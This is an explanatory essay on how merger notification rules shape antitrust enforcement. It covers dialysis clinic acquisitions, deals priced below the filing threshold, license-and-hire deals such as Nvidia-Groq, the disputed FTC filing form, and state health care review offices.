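To measure harm, Wollmann studied one industry, dialysis, where he could observe both the competition and the customers. A dialysis clinic cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients usually go three times a week for about four hours, so they choose a clinic near home, and a local market may have only two clinics. Because Medicare sets most of the prices, clinics compete for patients mainly on quality. When one company owns both clinics in a town, it has less reason to spend money on either.

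Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*, follows about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership from 1996 to 2017. Each clinic is worth only $3 million to $5 million, so for most of that period a company could buy a competing chain of a dozen clinics without telling the government. Companies had to report roughly half of the ownership changes. The FTC prevented about 300 by making companies sell the clinics in places where the merger would have hurt competition, but it let the rest of each purchase go ahead.

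To compare similar purchases, he calculates how much each one would have increased concentration in its local market. The usual index is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, in percent, so a merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* raises it by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², or 2*ab*. If three equal companies share a market and two of them merge, the index rises by about 2,200 points. Under their 2010 guidelines, the agencies presumed that a rise of more than 200 points in an already concentrated market would increase market power.

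The FTC's response to reported purchases followed the index closely. It almost never intervened when the buyer had no clinic nearby, and it forced a sale in close to 90 percent of the cases that would have left a market highly concentrated. The intervention rate for unreported purchases stayed near zero, even when the buyer ended up with every clinic in the area.

Reported purchases belong to bigger deals, so officials may challenge them more often because of their size. *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann 2020), an earlier version of the study, checks this by looking only at purchases that the FTC knew about, and finds that the FTC was no more likely to force a sale when the deal was larger. The threshold also produces nearly arbitrary differences. With clinics selling for $4 million each and the threshold at $75 million, a firm could buy a chain of 18 without notice, but buying a chain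 of 20 meant notifying the FTC about every clinic.

Patients did worse after the unreported purchases that sharply increased concentration. Survival rates fell by 2 percentage points, from 86 percent, and hospitalization rates rose by 4 points, from 64 percent. Both are adjusted for how sick the patients already were, and neither was getting worse before the purchases. Reported purchases showed no such pattern, presumably because the FTC had removed the dangerous ones. This would also explain why an earlier study of mergers between national dialysis chains, all large enough to require reporting, found no loss of quality.

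### What he measured and what he modeled

The rates of forced sales, survival and hospitalization were measured, but the study's best-known numbers, $2.1 billion in benefits and $10 million in costs, come from a model of what would have happened if companies had been required to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017.

In the model, patients weigh a clinic's quality against its distance, and companies choose the most profitable level of quality. Wollmann fits the model to patients' actual choices. He then assumes the FTC would have acted against the unreported purchases as often as it did against similar reported ones, and estimates how good the clinics would have been with more competition. Finally, he puts a dollar value on the years of life patients would have gained.

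The earlier version estimates that universal reporting would have prevented about 259 clinic purchases in 2007, in markets with just under 80,000 patients. Those patients' average survival would have been 1.2 percentage points higher, a gain of about 920 years of life, worth $109 million.

The cost figure covers only the government's work, not what companies would spend on filing. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a fairly large error would not close it. In the earlier version, the upper estimate of the agency's spending over the whole period was $49 million, a small fraction of $2.1 billion.

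That version assumes deterrence. Wollmann supposes that no company would propose a merger if the FTC were likely to force the sale of more than half the clinics, because negotiating a deal is expensive. He thinks the real cutoff is probably below 10 percent. The assumption is reasonable, and it helps keep the government's costs low, since under it an average of three-quarters of the mergers that would have required a serious investigation are never proposed. But Wollmann does not observe companies giving up deals in the dialysis study.

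Slight evidence even suggests that companies gave up few of the harmful deals they would have had to report. In the earlier version, the predicted rise in the index averaged 503 points for reported purchases and 477 for unreported ones. If companies had been avoiding such deals, reported purchases should have threatened competition less than unreported ones. The two groups differed only after the FTC had acted, with actual increases one year later averaging 150 points for reported purchases and 547 for unreported ones.

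The likely explanation is that a company buying a chain of several hundred clinics will accept having to sell some of them. In 2005 Fresenius, one of the two dominant dialysis companies, bought a rival with about 450 clinics, and the FTC required it to sell 103 clinics. A company that wants only the one other clinic in town would have no reason to go ahead if it expected to have to sell that clinic. Notice seems to discourage deals whose whole purpose is to reduce competition, and to make deals smaller when they would reduce competition only as a side effect. The evidence that companies stop attempting mergers still comes mainly from the 2019 study.

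The dialysis study answers Stapp's complaint for one industry, because it uses real local markets instead of industry codes and finds harm to patients. It does not show how many of the 324 additional mergers a year were harmful. Dialysis patients are poorly placed to alert the government to a merger. In other parts of health care, insurers probably complain when providers combine, and the FTC has prosecuted several exempt deals. Where customers are large and well informed, officials may lose less when companies stop filing.

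### What the comparison can and cannot isolate

The same law and courts cover deals on both sides of the threshold, so the difference in what companies did must come from the notice and the wait together.

Officials have not always agreed on how far they pursue exempt deals. In 2014, FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen said the agency was "generally challenging" reportable mergers, while a Justice Department official said the filing thresholds did not limit enforcement. The data fit Ohlhausen's description much better.

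The legal power behind the notice rule stayed the same, but it was harder to use against completed mergers. A former FTC commissioner estimated that investigating them takes twice as long. In the payoff model, notice raises the chance of a challenge, and the wait raises the chance that the challenge succeeds. For the most harmful dialysis purchases, the combined chance of being challenged and stopped rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent, a larger increase than in the model's invented figures.

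This evidence does not show how notice would affect mergers if nobody could go to court to challenge them. If Congress had required filings but abolished those lawsuits, firms might have gone ahead with the 324 mergers a year anyway.

The studies also can't separate the effect of notice from the effect of the wait, because the 2001 change removed both at once. The agencies have since varied the wait slightly for reported deals. Companies can ask to close early, and in fiscal 2019 the agencies granted 1,107 of 1,507 requests. From fiscal 2022 through 2024 they granted 8 of 2,983, so nearly everyone had to wait the full period. Companies reported 3,152, 1,805 and 2,031 deals in those three years, compared with 1,832 to 2,111 a year from 2016 to 2019.

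An extra few weeks of waiting evidently did not deter many harmless deals, though merger activity varies so much from year to year that a small effect would be invisible. The deals that used to receive early permission were also the ones that worried officials least. A company planning to buy its main competitor had always been likely to face the full wait, so these figures don't show how it would behave if it could close the deal on the same day it notified the government.

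## Staying out of review: deal size, deal form and what investors are told

Companies have less drastic ways to avoid the antitrust agencies than giving up a merger. A buyer may be able to bring the price just under the filing threshold, or to hire the other company's staff and license its technology instead of buying the company. If the deal is already exempt, the buyer can avoid drawing officials' attention by telling investors as little as the law allows, since officials read the same announcements.

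### Prices just below the threshold

In 2019 the filing threshold was $90 million. Suppose a buyer and a seller that year both thought a business was worth $95 million. They could agree on $85 million at closing and up to $10 million later if the business met certain targets, an arrangement called an earnout. The buyer values the whole deal for filing purposes and has to follow common valuation practice, but it has room for judgment because the later payment may never come due.

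John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart looked for stealth acquisitions among American mergers from 2001 to 2019. According to a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarizing their study, they found about 40 percent more deals than expected in a narrow band of prices just below the threshold. The figure describes only that band, so it does not mean that companies resize anything like 40 percent of mergers.

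The filing threshold rose every year after 2004, and the cluster of deals around it moved too, which buyers' preference for round prices such as $50 million would not explain. Kepler and colleagues also looked for a cluster at the following year's threshold, which had not yet taken effect, and found none. Nor did they find one among hotel and real estate deals, which never require notice. It is hard to think of an explanation other than the filing rule that fits all of these results.

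The tests provide less evidence about why companies want to avoid filing. The cluster contains a larger share of mergers between companies in the same industry, particularly when they operate in the same state and the industry is already concentrated. A buyer with a harmless deal might also trim the price to save a fee, some paperwork and a month's delay, but if those savings were the only motive, harmless deals should cluster as much as worrying ones.

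Share prices and retail prices after these deals also point to reduced competition. When a company bought a direct competitor just below the threshold, the share prices of other companies in the industry rose more than usual, as they would if investors expected the whole industry to be able to charge more. But investors may instead have guessed that those companies would be bought next. In retailing, where the researchers could follow individual products, rivals' prices jumped after the deal. This is stronger evidence, but it covers only one part of the economy.

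Sellers must have some reason to accept less, and the contracts suggest that they get part of the value back in other ways. In deals just below the threshold, buyers more often pay entirely in cash and keep the seller's chief executive, whose staying also makes an earnout more likely to pay off. Buyers also more often extend the insurance that protects the seller's directors from lawsuits, and agree to absorb more of any loss before claiming damages from the seller. With each of these terms, the buyer gives something up without raising the stated price. Ordinary small deals contain them too, so no single contract proves that anyone was avoiding review.

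The filing rules don't count everything a buyer pays. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest technology companies to list a decade of unreported acquisitions. According to *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022), many of these deals would have required notice if the threshold had counted debt, deferred pay and milestone payments to sellers. The rules do stop a buyer from getting under the threshold by purchasing a company's shares in two batches, because the agencies add the shares it already owns to the ones it is about to buy.

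### Small mergers whose price nobody can adjust

A private company's price is whatever the buyer and seller agree on. A public company has a visible stock market price, and its shareholders usually vote on the sale, so a buyer has much less room to adjust the price. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, therefore studied mergers between public companies and found no cluster of deals below the threshold.

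This helps confirm that clustering depends on flexible prices. It also fits slightly poorly with the evidence on deterrence, because if buyers were giving up public targets above the threshold, there should be a gap in deals there. Most small targets are private, so Wollmann's 2019 finding could still hold for mergers as a whole. Public companies worth so little are also fairly rare, so a modest gap would be easy to miss.

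Aggarwal and Baxamusa then asked what the companies did after merging. They compared mergers within $50 million of the threshold on either side, and repeated the comparison within $10 million. They also looked at how outcomes changed when the threshold rose in 2001.

In every comparison, companies cut research spending, patenting and investment more after unreported mergers than after reported ones. Their competitors cut back too, yet both the merged companies and their competitors became more profitable. This looks more like weaker competition than greater efficiency, because competitors should have lost business and earned less if the unreported mergers had simply made companies more efficient.

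In 2020, the agencies investigated only about 8.4 percent of the reported mergers that were within $50 million above the threshold. If notice affects what companies do in the other 92 percent, it must work partly by making them expect officials to watch them. Aggarwal and Baxamusa test this by looking at the order of a company's mergers. The cuts in research and investment were larger when an unreported merger came before the company's first reported one than when it came later. A company that has already been through review may expect more attention the next time, even for a deal it does not have to report. But the company may also just be older and better at absorbing the companies it buys, and the order of its mergers cannot rule that out.

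### Drugs that buyers drop

Drug companies can have a more specific reason to avoid review. Suppose a company sells a treatment, and a startup is developing a similar one. If the company buys the startup and finishes the new drug, many of the new drug's sales will replace sales of the old one. The company may earn more by buying the startup and abandoning the project.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, found that buyers were less likely to develop an acquired drug if it overlapped with their own products. The difference was larger when the buyer faced little competition or its patents were far from expiring. They conservatively estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their data were killer acquisitions, in which the buyer aimed to end the project. These were disproportionately common just below the threshold for antitrust review.

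Companies also drop drugs for ordinary reasons. *Killing Innovation*, a law article about these deals, says a buyer may keep the better of two similar projects, discover a problem that affects a whole class of drugs, or move the startup's resources to other work. It concludes that the evidence so far does not show much harm to consumers. These reasons probably explain many abandoned projects, but they don't explain why projects are abandoned more often just below a filing threshold than just above it. That pattern is some of the best evidence about motive in the study, although few drug deals can fall so close to the threshold.

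### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A larger company can also get what it values most in a startup through a license-and-hire deal, in which it pays to license the startup's technology and hires its leaders and many of its engineers. The startup keeps its name and remaining business, and because the license is non-exclusive, it may still license the technology to others. The companies don't treat the arrangement as an acquisition, but ProMarket, an online publication about competition policy, calls it a "quasi-merger."

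Microsoft made such a deal with the AI startup Inflection in March 2024, hiring its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Wccftech's *No, NVIDIA Isn't Acquiring Groq, But Jensen Just Executed a 'Surgical' Masterclass* puts the deal's value at $653 million. Later that year, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI.

Buyers would not need this structure for the smallest startups. The filing threshold is about four times higher when the target has few assets on its books, as is typical when its value lies in intellectual property. In 2022, a buyer could pay up to $404 million for some startups without telling the agencies. Microsoft paid well above that, so an outright purchase at the same price would presumably have required notice.

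The largest of these deals is between Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models. On December 24, 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, along with its president and other staff. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026), in a letter to Nvidia about the deal, give the price as $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives it as $17 billion.

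Nvidia and Groq did not file a merger notice. Nvidia says it did not acquire Groq and that Groq remains a separate and independent business, according to Barchart's *As Lawmakers Zero In on Nvidia-Groq Deal, Should You Be Worried* (2026). The senators think the deal gave Nvidia all of Groq's assets and that the companies appear to have designed it to escape antitrust review.

Soon after the announcement, the Justice Department opened an investigation into whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and it has sent the company a formal request for information. Reuters relayed this in September 2026 from the *New York Times*, which cited two people familiar with the matter. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced in January 2026 that the commission would investigate such hiring deals by large technology companies, according to Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), who had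 urged both agencies to act.

In March the two agencies said they had noticed more unreported deals with "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant," according to the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). Some left a startup legally intact but unable to compete. The agencies said they were concerned that companies had structured some of these deals to avoid filing, a much more cautious claim than the senators made.

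### How much anyone knows about motive

Nobody disputes that Nvidia paid billions of dollars, hired Groq's leaders and filed no notice. The claim that it chose this structure to avoid review is an inference. Nvidia may have wanted the engineers and the chip designs but not Groq's customers, contracts and debts. It may also have wanted to move fast, but that motive is hard to separate from avoiding review, since much of the delay in buying a company of that size comes from the review.

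After its Groq deal, Nvidia paid $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, another AI startup, and hired 109 of its staff, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The repetition somewhat strengthens the inference that Nvidia chose this structure to avoid review. But a company might also repeat a structure because it suits the technology business, and outsiders can't tell which motive applies from the pattern alone.

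Researchers can test whether firms price deals to avoid review because the threshold changes every year and they can see whether deal prices change with it. They can't run the same test on the form of a deal, because the legal distinction between a license and a purchase has not changed. The Justice Department is better placed to investigate that motive because it can ask for the messages in which executives and lawyers compared a license with an acquisition, and those might show why they chose one over the other.

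Even then the government would have a difficult case. According to The Next Web, the test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. Officials would have to argue that the deal worked as a merger despite its form. A court would also struggle to undo the deal, because a judge who can order a company to sell a factory can hardly order several hundred engineers to return to their old employer.

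The agencies are considering whether to change the filing rules to cover these deals. Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment* (2026) points out that any new rule would need to distinguish them from everyday business, because companies routinely sign non-exclusive licenses and hire people from one another. Without a good definition, officials could receive many useless notices. The agencies might require notice only when a company licenses a startup's technology and also hires, say, half its staff. That would be workable, but some buyers would presumably hire just under half to avoid filing.

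Similar problems arise with convertible securities, which an investor can later exchange for voting shares. The agencies say some companies have used them to complete deals above the filing threshold without giving notice at the time. Notice may be due only when the securities are exchanged, after the competitor is gone. Officials then get a filing and a waiting period, but the deal they are reviewing has already taken effect.

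### Keeping the news from investors

Even an exempt deal carries what lawyers call "detection risk," the chance that someone will notice an antitrust problem. Barrios and Wollmann quote a 2013 legal guide that advises that "the likelihood of detection also informs the transacting parties' antitrust strategy" and warns that a press release or newspaper article could alert officials.

If a merger will raise a public company's profits, announcing it raises the share price at once, which benefits shareholders who plan to sell soon. If the company says nothing, the price rises only as the profits arrive. Barrios and Wollmann reason that managers will accept this delay when antitrust officials might challenge the deal, and they found a rule that lets them test the idea.

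Under securities law, a public company that completes a purchase worth at least 10 percent of its own assets must promptly describe it in a public report. Below that threshold, the company can usually choose whether to disclose the purchase. Because the threshold depends on the buyer's size, a $20 million purchase might require a report from one company but not from another. Barrios and Wollmann compared deals from 2002 to 2016 that were just above and just below 10 percent, leaving out those large enough to require a merger notice.

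At the 10 percent line, the share of deals with a public report jumped by 34 percentage points, and the share between companies in the same industry fell by 11 points. Some deals above the line had no public report and some below it did, so the effect of reporting is estimated by dividing the second figure by the first. The result suggests that having to report a deal makes it about 32 percentage points less likely to be a merger within one industry. The estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level but applies only to deals near the line.

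They then ran the same comparison on mergers that did require notice to the antitrust agencies. Public reports again jumped at 10 percent, but the share of same-industry deals did not change. This is a strong check, because if large purchases of competitors were unusual for some financial reason, the drop should have appeared in both groups. It appeared only among mergers that did not require notice, where officials could learn something new from the public report.

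The finding also helps separate the effect of notice from that of the waiting period, which evidence from the 2001 reform could not do, because the securities report comes after the deal has closed and involves no wait. Companies still seem to have avoided deals they would have to disclose, which suggests that disclosure can change behavior without any delay, at least when someone can sue afterward. Some companies may only have made a purchase slightly smaller to stay under 10 percent. The study checks how deals are distributed around that threshold, but the effect is probably a mixture of deals that never happened and deals that went undisclosed.

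Hidden mergers are harder to count because nobody announced them. Barrios and Wollmann use the total cash that public companies must report spending on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $60 million and announced one purchase for $25 million, the other $35 million went to deals it did not disclose. These gaps total $2.3 trillion between 2002 and 2016. The undisclosed deals made up more than 30 percent of all mergers by value and 77 percent by number.

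Most of those deals probably had nothing to do with antitrust. A large company has little reason to announce that it bought a three-person firm. Undisclosed mergers are most common in local services, including health care, where a small purchase can matter a good deal to customers. This pattern is consistent with companies keeping deals quiet to avoid antitrust review, but local businesses are also small and of little interest to investors.

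Wollmann's follow-up study of mergers without published prices provides more evidence. Before 2001, the numbers of deals with and without published prices rose and fell together. After Congress raised the filing threshold, they diverged, and by 2011 deals without published prices had grown nearly 50 percent relative to the others. This is what one would expect if publishing a price had become risky. Officials already know the price of a deal that must be reported, so publishing it gives them no new information, but publishing the price of an exempt deal might attract their attention.

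He could work out the price of some of these deals from the buyer's annual accounts. Most were worth between $10 million and $100 million, so the original law would have covered many of them, but the amended law did not. Counting them adds $385 billion to the $273 billion of output affected by exempt same-industry mergers with published prices. (The study prints the $273 billion as "million", but its total adds up only in billions.) The comparison over time is less convincing than the test at the 10 percent line, because growth after 2001 in purchases by private investors, who have no public shareholders to inform, would produce the same trend.

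### Asking for more in the notice

The FTC responded to worries about missed mergers mainly by asking for more information about the mergers that companies already had to report. A longer filing form, which took effect on February 10, 2025, required companies to describe, among other things, where they competed with each other and where one supplied the other. The form was meant to help officials spot harmful mergers within the first 30 days and leave harmless ones alone.

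To justify the rule, the commission cited Wollmann's finding that enforcement falls by about 90 percent when companies do not have to give notice. That finding compares notice with no notice, so it does not show that a longer form works better than a shorter one. A longer form also has no effect on deals that nobody files.

The FTC estimated that the new form would triple the cost of filing, much of which is the time lawyers and executives spend preparing it. Many dealmakers have since found that estimate far too low, according to Milbank's *HSR Re-Form* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued, and on February 12, 2026, Judge Kernodle of the federal district court in eastern Texas threw out the rule. He held that the FTC had exceeded its authority because it had not shown that the new form was "necessary and appropriate." He also held that the rule was arbitrary because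 the agency had not demonstrated that the benefits reasonably outweighed the added cost, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay* (2026).

The appeals court briefly kept the new form in place, then let the ruling take effect on March 19. Companies went back to the old form, though they may still use the new, longer one. Six days later the agencies asked the public how to improve the form, and the FTC said it might write a new rule however the case ended.

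By then officials had reviewed more than 3,000 filings on the longer form, but their questions show how little they could prove. They asked for examples of harmful mergers that had escaped close review before the new form, and asked whether fewer unnecessary investigations would justify the expense. The judge had found much the same gaps in the original rule.

The longer form did not obviously discourage companies from merging. Companies reported 225 deals in November 2024, before it took effect, and 227 in November 2025, while it was in force. They reported 260 in November 2026, after the old form had returned, according to Robinson (2026), *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*. The 2025 and 2026 figures are preliminary, and the economy was growing quickly in 2026, so the increase may have nothing to do with paperwork. Even a tripled filing cost is small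 for a deal worth several hundred million dollars. It would matter more to companies near the threshold, where a costlier form gives them another reason to lower the price and stay below it. Checking whether more deals clustered below the threshold during the year of the new form would be a better test than counting total filings.

Officials can still get much of the missing information. During the first waiting period, they can send a "voluntary access letter" asking for material that the longer form required, according to Hunton's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form*. A company may refuse, but the agencies can then demand the same material in a second request. This puts the burden on deals that already look suspicious, but officials need to suspect something before they know what to ask for.

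On May 26, 2026, the court agreed to pause the appeal while the FTC considered a new rule, which the commission hoped to propose by the end of the year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026). The pause runs through December 31, with a progress report due every 60 days. The Chamber objected in its comment to the agencies that they were using an unlawful form as their starting point, according to Epstein Becker Green's *HSR Form Dispute* (2026).

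Whatever form officials use, they depend on companies to complete it properly. The investment firm KKR faces a proposed $250 million penalty over alleged filing violations, compared with the $5.6 million that the three energy companies paid for combining their businesses too early. The KKR settlement has a court deadline of December 22, 2026.

Companies can also change a deal after they have reported it. Some offer to sell part of the business late in an investigation, or after the agencies have sued. The offer may solve the problem, but officials have spent months collecting documents about a different deal and cannot restart the waiting period to study the new one. They are considering whether to require another filing, which would give them time to examine a late offer but might also make companies less willing to offer anything.

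## Reviewers with no power to block: state health care reviews and chemical notices

Massachusetts and California have each created an office that can study a health care deal, publish its findings and make the parties wait, but cannot forbid the deal. These offices are a better test of review without a veto than the federal agencies that receive merger notices, because the federal agencies can also sue. The test is still imperfect, since each state office can pass its findings to officials who do have power over the parties.

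Until 2016, federal chemicals law let a company start making a new chemical if the government did not respond within 90 days. Congress then changed the law so that a company could no longer start without a response.

### Two offices that can study but not forbid

Massachusetts set up its Health Policy Commission in 2012 to slow the growth of health spending. Hospitals, doctors' groups and other providers must give it at least 60 days' notice of a "material change," such as a merger or an agreement to negotiate jointly with insurers. The commission then has 30 days for an initial review. According to the commission's *Material Change Notices and Cost and Market Impact Reviews*, those 30 days begin only when the parties have supplied everything the staff asked for, so the initial review can end more than 30 days after the parties first file.

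If a deal seems likely to have a significant effect on costs or competition, the commission can open a cost and market impact review. The parties get 21 days to supply information, and the staff have up to 104 days to study the deal and write a preliminary report. The parties then have up to 30 days to reply, and the commission has up to another 30 to finish. After the final report, the parties must wait 30 days before closing. Including the commission's initial review of the deal, the process can take up to 245 days without extensions.

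After its review, the commission cannot prohibit the deal or attach conditions, but it can refer its report to the attorney general, the public health department or another agency. The law requires a referral to the attorney general when a provider meets three criteria concerning its market share, its prices and how much its patients' care costs, according to the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation (2025).

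California's Office of Health Care Affordability began taking notices in April 2024. It requires 90 days' notice of a deal, then either waives an in-depth review or orders one. The review should produce a preliminary report within 90 days, but Ropes & Gray's *California's Office of Health Care Affordability Initiates First Cost and Market Impact* (2025) notes that the office can pause that deadline while it seeks more information. The parties cannot close the deal until 60 days after the final report. The office then works with other state agencies on any problem it found, and the attorney general keeps separate powers over health care deals.

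Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, the California office does not review certain nonprofit transactions that the attorney general already reviews, though the attorney general may ask it to study one. So the attorney general, who has more power than the office, handles some of the deals that would best test a reviewer without a veto.

### Few in-depth reviews, and no count of abandoned deals

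Massachusetts had reviewed 204 market changes since 2013, according to the Massachusetts Health Policy Commission's *HPC Board Meeting* (2026). These included 45 deals among doctors' groups and 31 involving acute care hospitals. At least six of the proposed deals, about 3 percent, received in-depth reviews. Partners HealthCare, then the state's largest hospital system, was the buyer in four of those six.

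California's early numbers are less clear. By July 2025 the state's Office of Health Care Affordability had received 26 notices and ordered one in-depth review. Mintz (2025) reported that the office had waived the review in 23 cases and had two pending, while Husch Blackwell's *California-Based Healthcare Transaction Subjected to OHCA's First Cost and Market Review* put the figures at 20 and five. The office received notice of nine more deals in the first half of 2026, according to its *Health Care Affordability Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). By July 2026 it had completed one in-depth review and had another under way.

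Neither state's figures show how many companies dropped or changed a deal because of a review. Massachusetts sorts its 204 notices by type of deal but doesn't list outcomes. California's list of completed reviews includes no withdrawn deals, but it covers only the first half of 2026. Lists of notices also leave out mergers that were never proposed.

The Oregon Health Authority, by contrast, can refuse a deal. Its *Health Care Market Oversight 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives outcomes through the end of 2025.

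| | Massachusetts | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer forbid a deal? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it attach conditions? | No | No | Yes |
| Deals or notices | 204 market changes, 2013 to February 2026 | 26 notices to July 2025; 9 more deals in January–June 2026 | 53 transactions, March 2022 to December 2025 |
| In-depth reviews | At least 6 proposed deals | 2 by July 2026 | 6 |
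| Outcomes | No published total for dropped or changed deals | No published total for dropped or changed deals | 23 approved, 13 approved with conditions, 7 withdrawn, none refused |

Oregon has never used its veto. Companies withdrew seven deals, some for reasons unrelated to the state. Option Care lost its target to a higher bid from UnitedHealth, and Kroger and Albertsons gave up their merger after a federal judge blocked it. Notices rose from five in 2022, when the program ran for only ten months, to 22 in 2025. The veto power has evidently not deterred companies in general, although it may have discouraged particular deals.

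Oregon exercises its power through conditions, which it attached to 13 of the 36 deals it approved. When Adventist Health bought a hospital in The Dalles in 2023, for example, it had to promise not to cut services significantly without the state's approval. In 2025 the hospital had to apply to go from 49 beds to 25, which it wanted to do to qualify for a federal program. The state agreed after taking more than 90 public comments. Massachusetts could have advised the hospital to keep its beds, but it would have needed another agency to make the advice binding.

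A higher rate of conditions in Oregon may partly reflect the types of deals the state reviews. Its program covers insurers and pharmacy companies but excludes deals involving long-term care facilities, while California's first in-depth review involved nursing homes.

### Partners HealthCare and South Shore Hospital

The commission's first in-depth review is the best case for studying whether a report can stop a deal. In 2013 Partners wanted to buy South Shore Hospital, south of Boston, and Harbor Medical Associates, a nearby doctors' group. That December the commission published a preliminary estimate that the hospital deal would raise health spending by $23 million to $26 million a year, partly because patients would shift to more expensive providers.

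WBUR's *Under Pressure To Control Costs, Partners And South Shore Forge Ahead* (2013) pointed out that the commission had no authority to stop the merger. Partners did not back down, and in January it and South Shore Hospital rejected the findings in their *Response to the Health Policy Commission's Preliminary CMIR Report* (2014). The commission's final report of February 19 treated its estimate as a minimum and said the deals should go to the attorney general, according to the Associated Press (2014).

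Attorney General Martha Coakley was already investigating Partners and chose to settle. In June 2014 her office and Partners asked a state court to approve a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge can enforce. Under the proposed terms, Partners could buy South Shore and another system, Hallmark Health, in return for temporary limits on its prices and growth.

Opponents of the settlement now began to use the Massachusetts Health Policy Commission's work. Ronald Mariano, the majority leader of the state House, cited the spending estimate in a letter that month. Mariano (2014) also objected that the attorney general had negotiated privately with Partners while the commission was still reviewing the Hallmark deal. The commission sent its findings to the court during the public comment period.

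In January 2015 Judge Janet Sanders refused to approve the settlement. Maura Healey, who had just succeeded Coakley, had said she would sue to stop the South Shore purchase if the judge rejected the settlement. Partners abandoned the purchase in February.

The report alone did not stop the deal, because Partners carried on after both versions. Nor did it persuade Coakley to block the deal. Partners gave up only when it had lost the settlement and faced a lawsuit from a new attorney general who wanted to win it. The court and the new attorney general therefore appear to have changed the result.

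But the commission may have changed what happened in court. A judge considering a settlement usually hears mainly from the two sides that want it approved. This judge and the people who wrote in to object also had a cost estimate from a state body with no stake in the agreement. She might have rejected the settlement anyway, since price limits that expire do little about a permanent merger. The attorney general also changed at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much the report contributed.

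In later cases, too, the outcome depended on another official's power. As Capps, Fukushima and colleagues recount, Beth Israel Deaconess, Lahey and other providers agreed to merge in July 2017, and the commission opened an in-depth review. The commission could describe the likely rise in prices but had no power to cap it. After it reported, Attorney General Healey let the merger proceed in return for a seven-year limit on price increases, among other terms.

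In 2026 the commission reviewed a plan by Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) to bring 37 of CVS's MinuteClinic sites into its network as they became primary care clinics. The preliminary report estimated that the plan would add $40.2 million in spending. MinuteClinic and Mass General Brigham's *Response to HPC Preliminary Report* (2026) criticized how that figure was calculated, and the final report in June lowered it only to $39.9 million.

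The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission sent that report to the public health department, which licenses clinics, and to MassHealth, the state's Medicaid program, according to its *HPC Issues Final Cost and Market Impact Review Report*. According to CommonWealth Beacon, the report let the partnership advance but included new stipulations on how the clinics would deliver care. The commission cannot enforce those stipulations itself, but a company that needs a clinic license has good reason to take them seriously, and the licensing threat is much more routine than an antitrust suit.

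### A long wait without a refusal

In California's first completed review, a 90-day notice period became a wait of more than 14 months, even though the office had no power to stop the deal. BrightSpring Health Services had agreed to sell ResCare, which runs homes and day programs for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, to a competitor, Sevita. The state received notice on March 23, 2025, and ordered an in-depth review on November 4. It issued its final report on April 8, 2026, and the 60-day wait that followed ran until June 7.

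The California Office of Health Care Affordability's *Cost and Market Impact Review* (2026) found that the sale was unlikely to raise costs much, because the companies' combined market shares would change little and government programs limited what they could charge. Its greater concern was care. State inspectors' citations against Sevita had risen sharply in 2023 and 2024, and the review warned that Sevita's finances might lead it to invest less in quality or close facilities. The preliminary version received one public comment, which supported the findings.

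The critical report did not prevent the deal. BrightSpring completed the sale in 2026 for $835 million, according to Bates White, the consultancy that helped write the report. Sevita may run the homes more carefully now that the state has published the company's record, but it is too early to know. Other regulators also examined the sale, so California may not have caused the whole delay.

The other in-depth review has been even slower. Covenant Care planned to transfer 22 nursing homes to several operators, and California decided to study three purchases by one of them, the Ensign Group. The California Office of Health Care Affordability (2025) expected to publish a preliminary report by September 22, 2025, unless it paused or extended the review, which was still open in July 2026.

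A seller that needs cash might rather accept a modest condition than a year's delay, so an office that can pause its own review period has some bargaining power. Neither California case shows a company offering concessions to save time, but private bargaining would leave little trace.

Both states have recently broadened their notice requirements. Massachusetts added deals involving significant equity investors and large transfers of assets, and it can now demand data for five years after a deal. Its amended rules took effect on May 8, 2026, according to Robinson+Cole's *Massachusetts HPC Expands Reporting Requirements and Oversight Authority*. California extended its law to private equity firms, hedge funds and companies that manage medical practices. These changes will make it harder to compare notice counts from before and after 2026, since a rise could come entirely from the new categories.

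Colorado and Washington chose a simpler design in 2025. Companies that file a federal merger notice and meet certain conditions must also send one to the state attorney general, who can sue. No separate office writes a report. Comparing those states with Massachusetts might eventually show what a public study adds, but their laws are still too new.

### New chemicals when silence meant yes

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical. The agency could extend the period to 180 days. If it took no action, the company could start production.

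The EPA had more power than the state health offices. If it lacked the data to judge a chemical that might be dangerous, it could propose an order restricting or prohibiting production until the company supplied it. But the company could keep the order from taking effect by filing objections, and the agency then had to ask a federal court for an injunction. Usually the two sides negotiated, and the company agreed to suspend the 90-day review period while they did.

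Companies had to submit the safety data they already had but did not have to run any tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data. EPA scientists mostly had to estimate a chemical's dangers from its structure and what they knew about similar substances.

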